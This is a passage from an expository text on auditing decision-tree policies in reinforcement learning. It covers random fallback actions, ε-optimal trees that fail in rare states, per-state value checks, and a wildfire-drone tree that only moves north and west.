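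ReShap's tests are short but hard to interpret. A neural network first compresses four screen images of 84 × 84 pixels into 16 numbers, and the tree tests those numbers. A test such as "feature 7 ≤ 0.3" is as short as any in this field, but nobody knows in advance what feature 7 stands for. Qian and colleagues use a large language model to put their simplified policies into words. The network that computes the features also remains part of the policy, so an audit of the tree alone is incomplete.

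One answer is to allow only tests on single, named variables, as dtPAYNT does. This makes node counts more comparable but some trees larger. For example, the cruise-control tree that preserves every safe action is small only if its nodes can test a formula from physics. An engineer who knows the formula will prefer the small tree, but most other people won't be able to follow either version.

The fallback action chooses at random, so the tree does not show which action the policy will take. In their work on reinforcement learning for trees, Kohler and colleagues call interpreting random policies an open problem. Randomness also makes incidents harder to reconstruct, because a second run from the same state may go differently.

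The policy also depends on how the modeller divided up the actions. Suppose a car can brake or accelerate in some state, and the leaf specifies neither. The fallback then accelerates with probability ½. If the modeller splits braking into three strengths, there are four actions and the probability falls to ¼. This changes the policy and its value, even though the tree is the same.

Andriushchenko and colleagues reply that the available actions are usually known from another source. Reinforcement learning, for example, often uses masks or shields, which block impossible or unsafe actions. This ensures that the policy can run, but the reader still doesn't know what it will do. Switching off the reductions that depend on random choices, as dtControl 2+ε allows, removes much of the problem but makes the tree larger. On a finite model, a program can at least show the auditor where the policy is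 random, without enlarging the tree. It lists the reachable states in which the fallback chooses between several actions, and how often the process visits them.

Rare states may matter most for safety, and an ε-optimal tree may neglect them. If a robot's usual exit is blocked in one run out of 10,000, a tree with ε = 0.001 may fail every time this happens. The permitted loss also adds up. The five-node tree for the hillside robot may fail up to once more per 1,000 runs than the best policy, or up to 1,000 more times in a million runs.

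An auditor can check whether a tree does badly in rare situations. The equations that give the policy's value from the initial state also give its value from every other state it can reach. Comparing these values with the optimal ones shows in which states the tree does worst. The auditor can also start the model in a rare situation and require a small loss from there, or require the tree to agree with a safe policy everywhere, as the first version of dtControl did. A neural policy needs the same precautions, and the same calculations work for it on a finite model.

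Calculating values or proving properties cannot reveal that the model is wrong, because both take the model as given. A readable rule helps most here, if the reader knows the real system. Silva and colleagues also trained a policy for drones that track two wildfires on a simulated map. Their tree outperformed the network, with an average reward of −36.4 against −86.7. It checks the distances to the north and west, moves in those directions, and never uses the actions "south" and "east". This works well in the simulation because the fires always spread from the south-east to the north-west. A firefighter who reads the tree can see at once that the drones would not follow the fires south or east if the wind turned.
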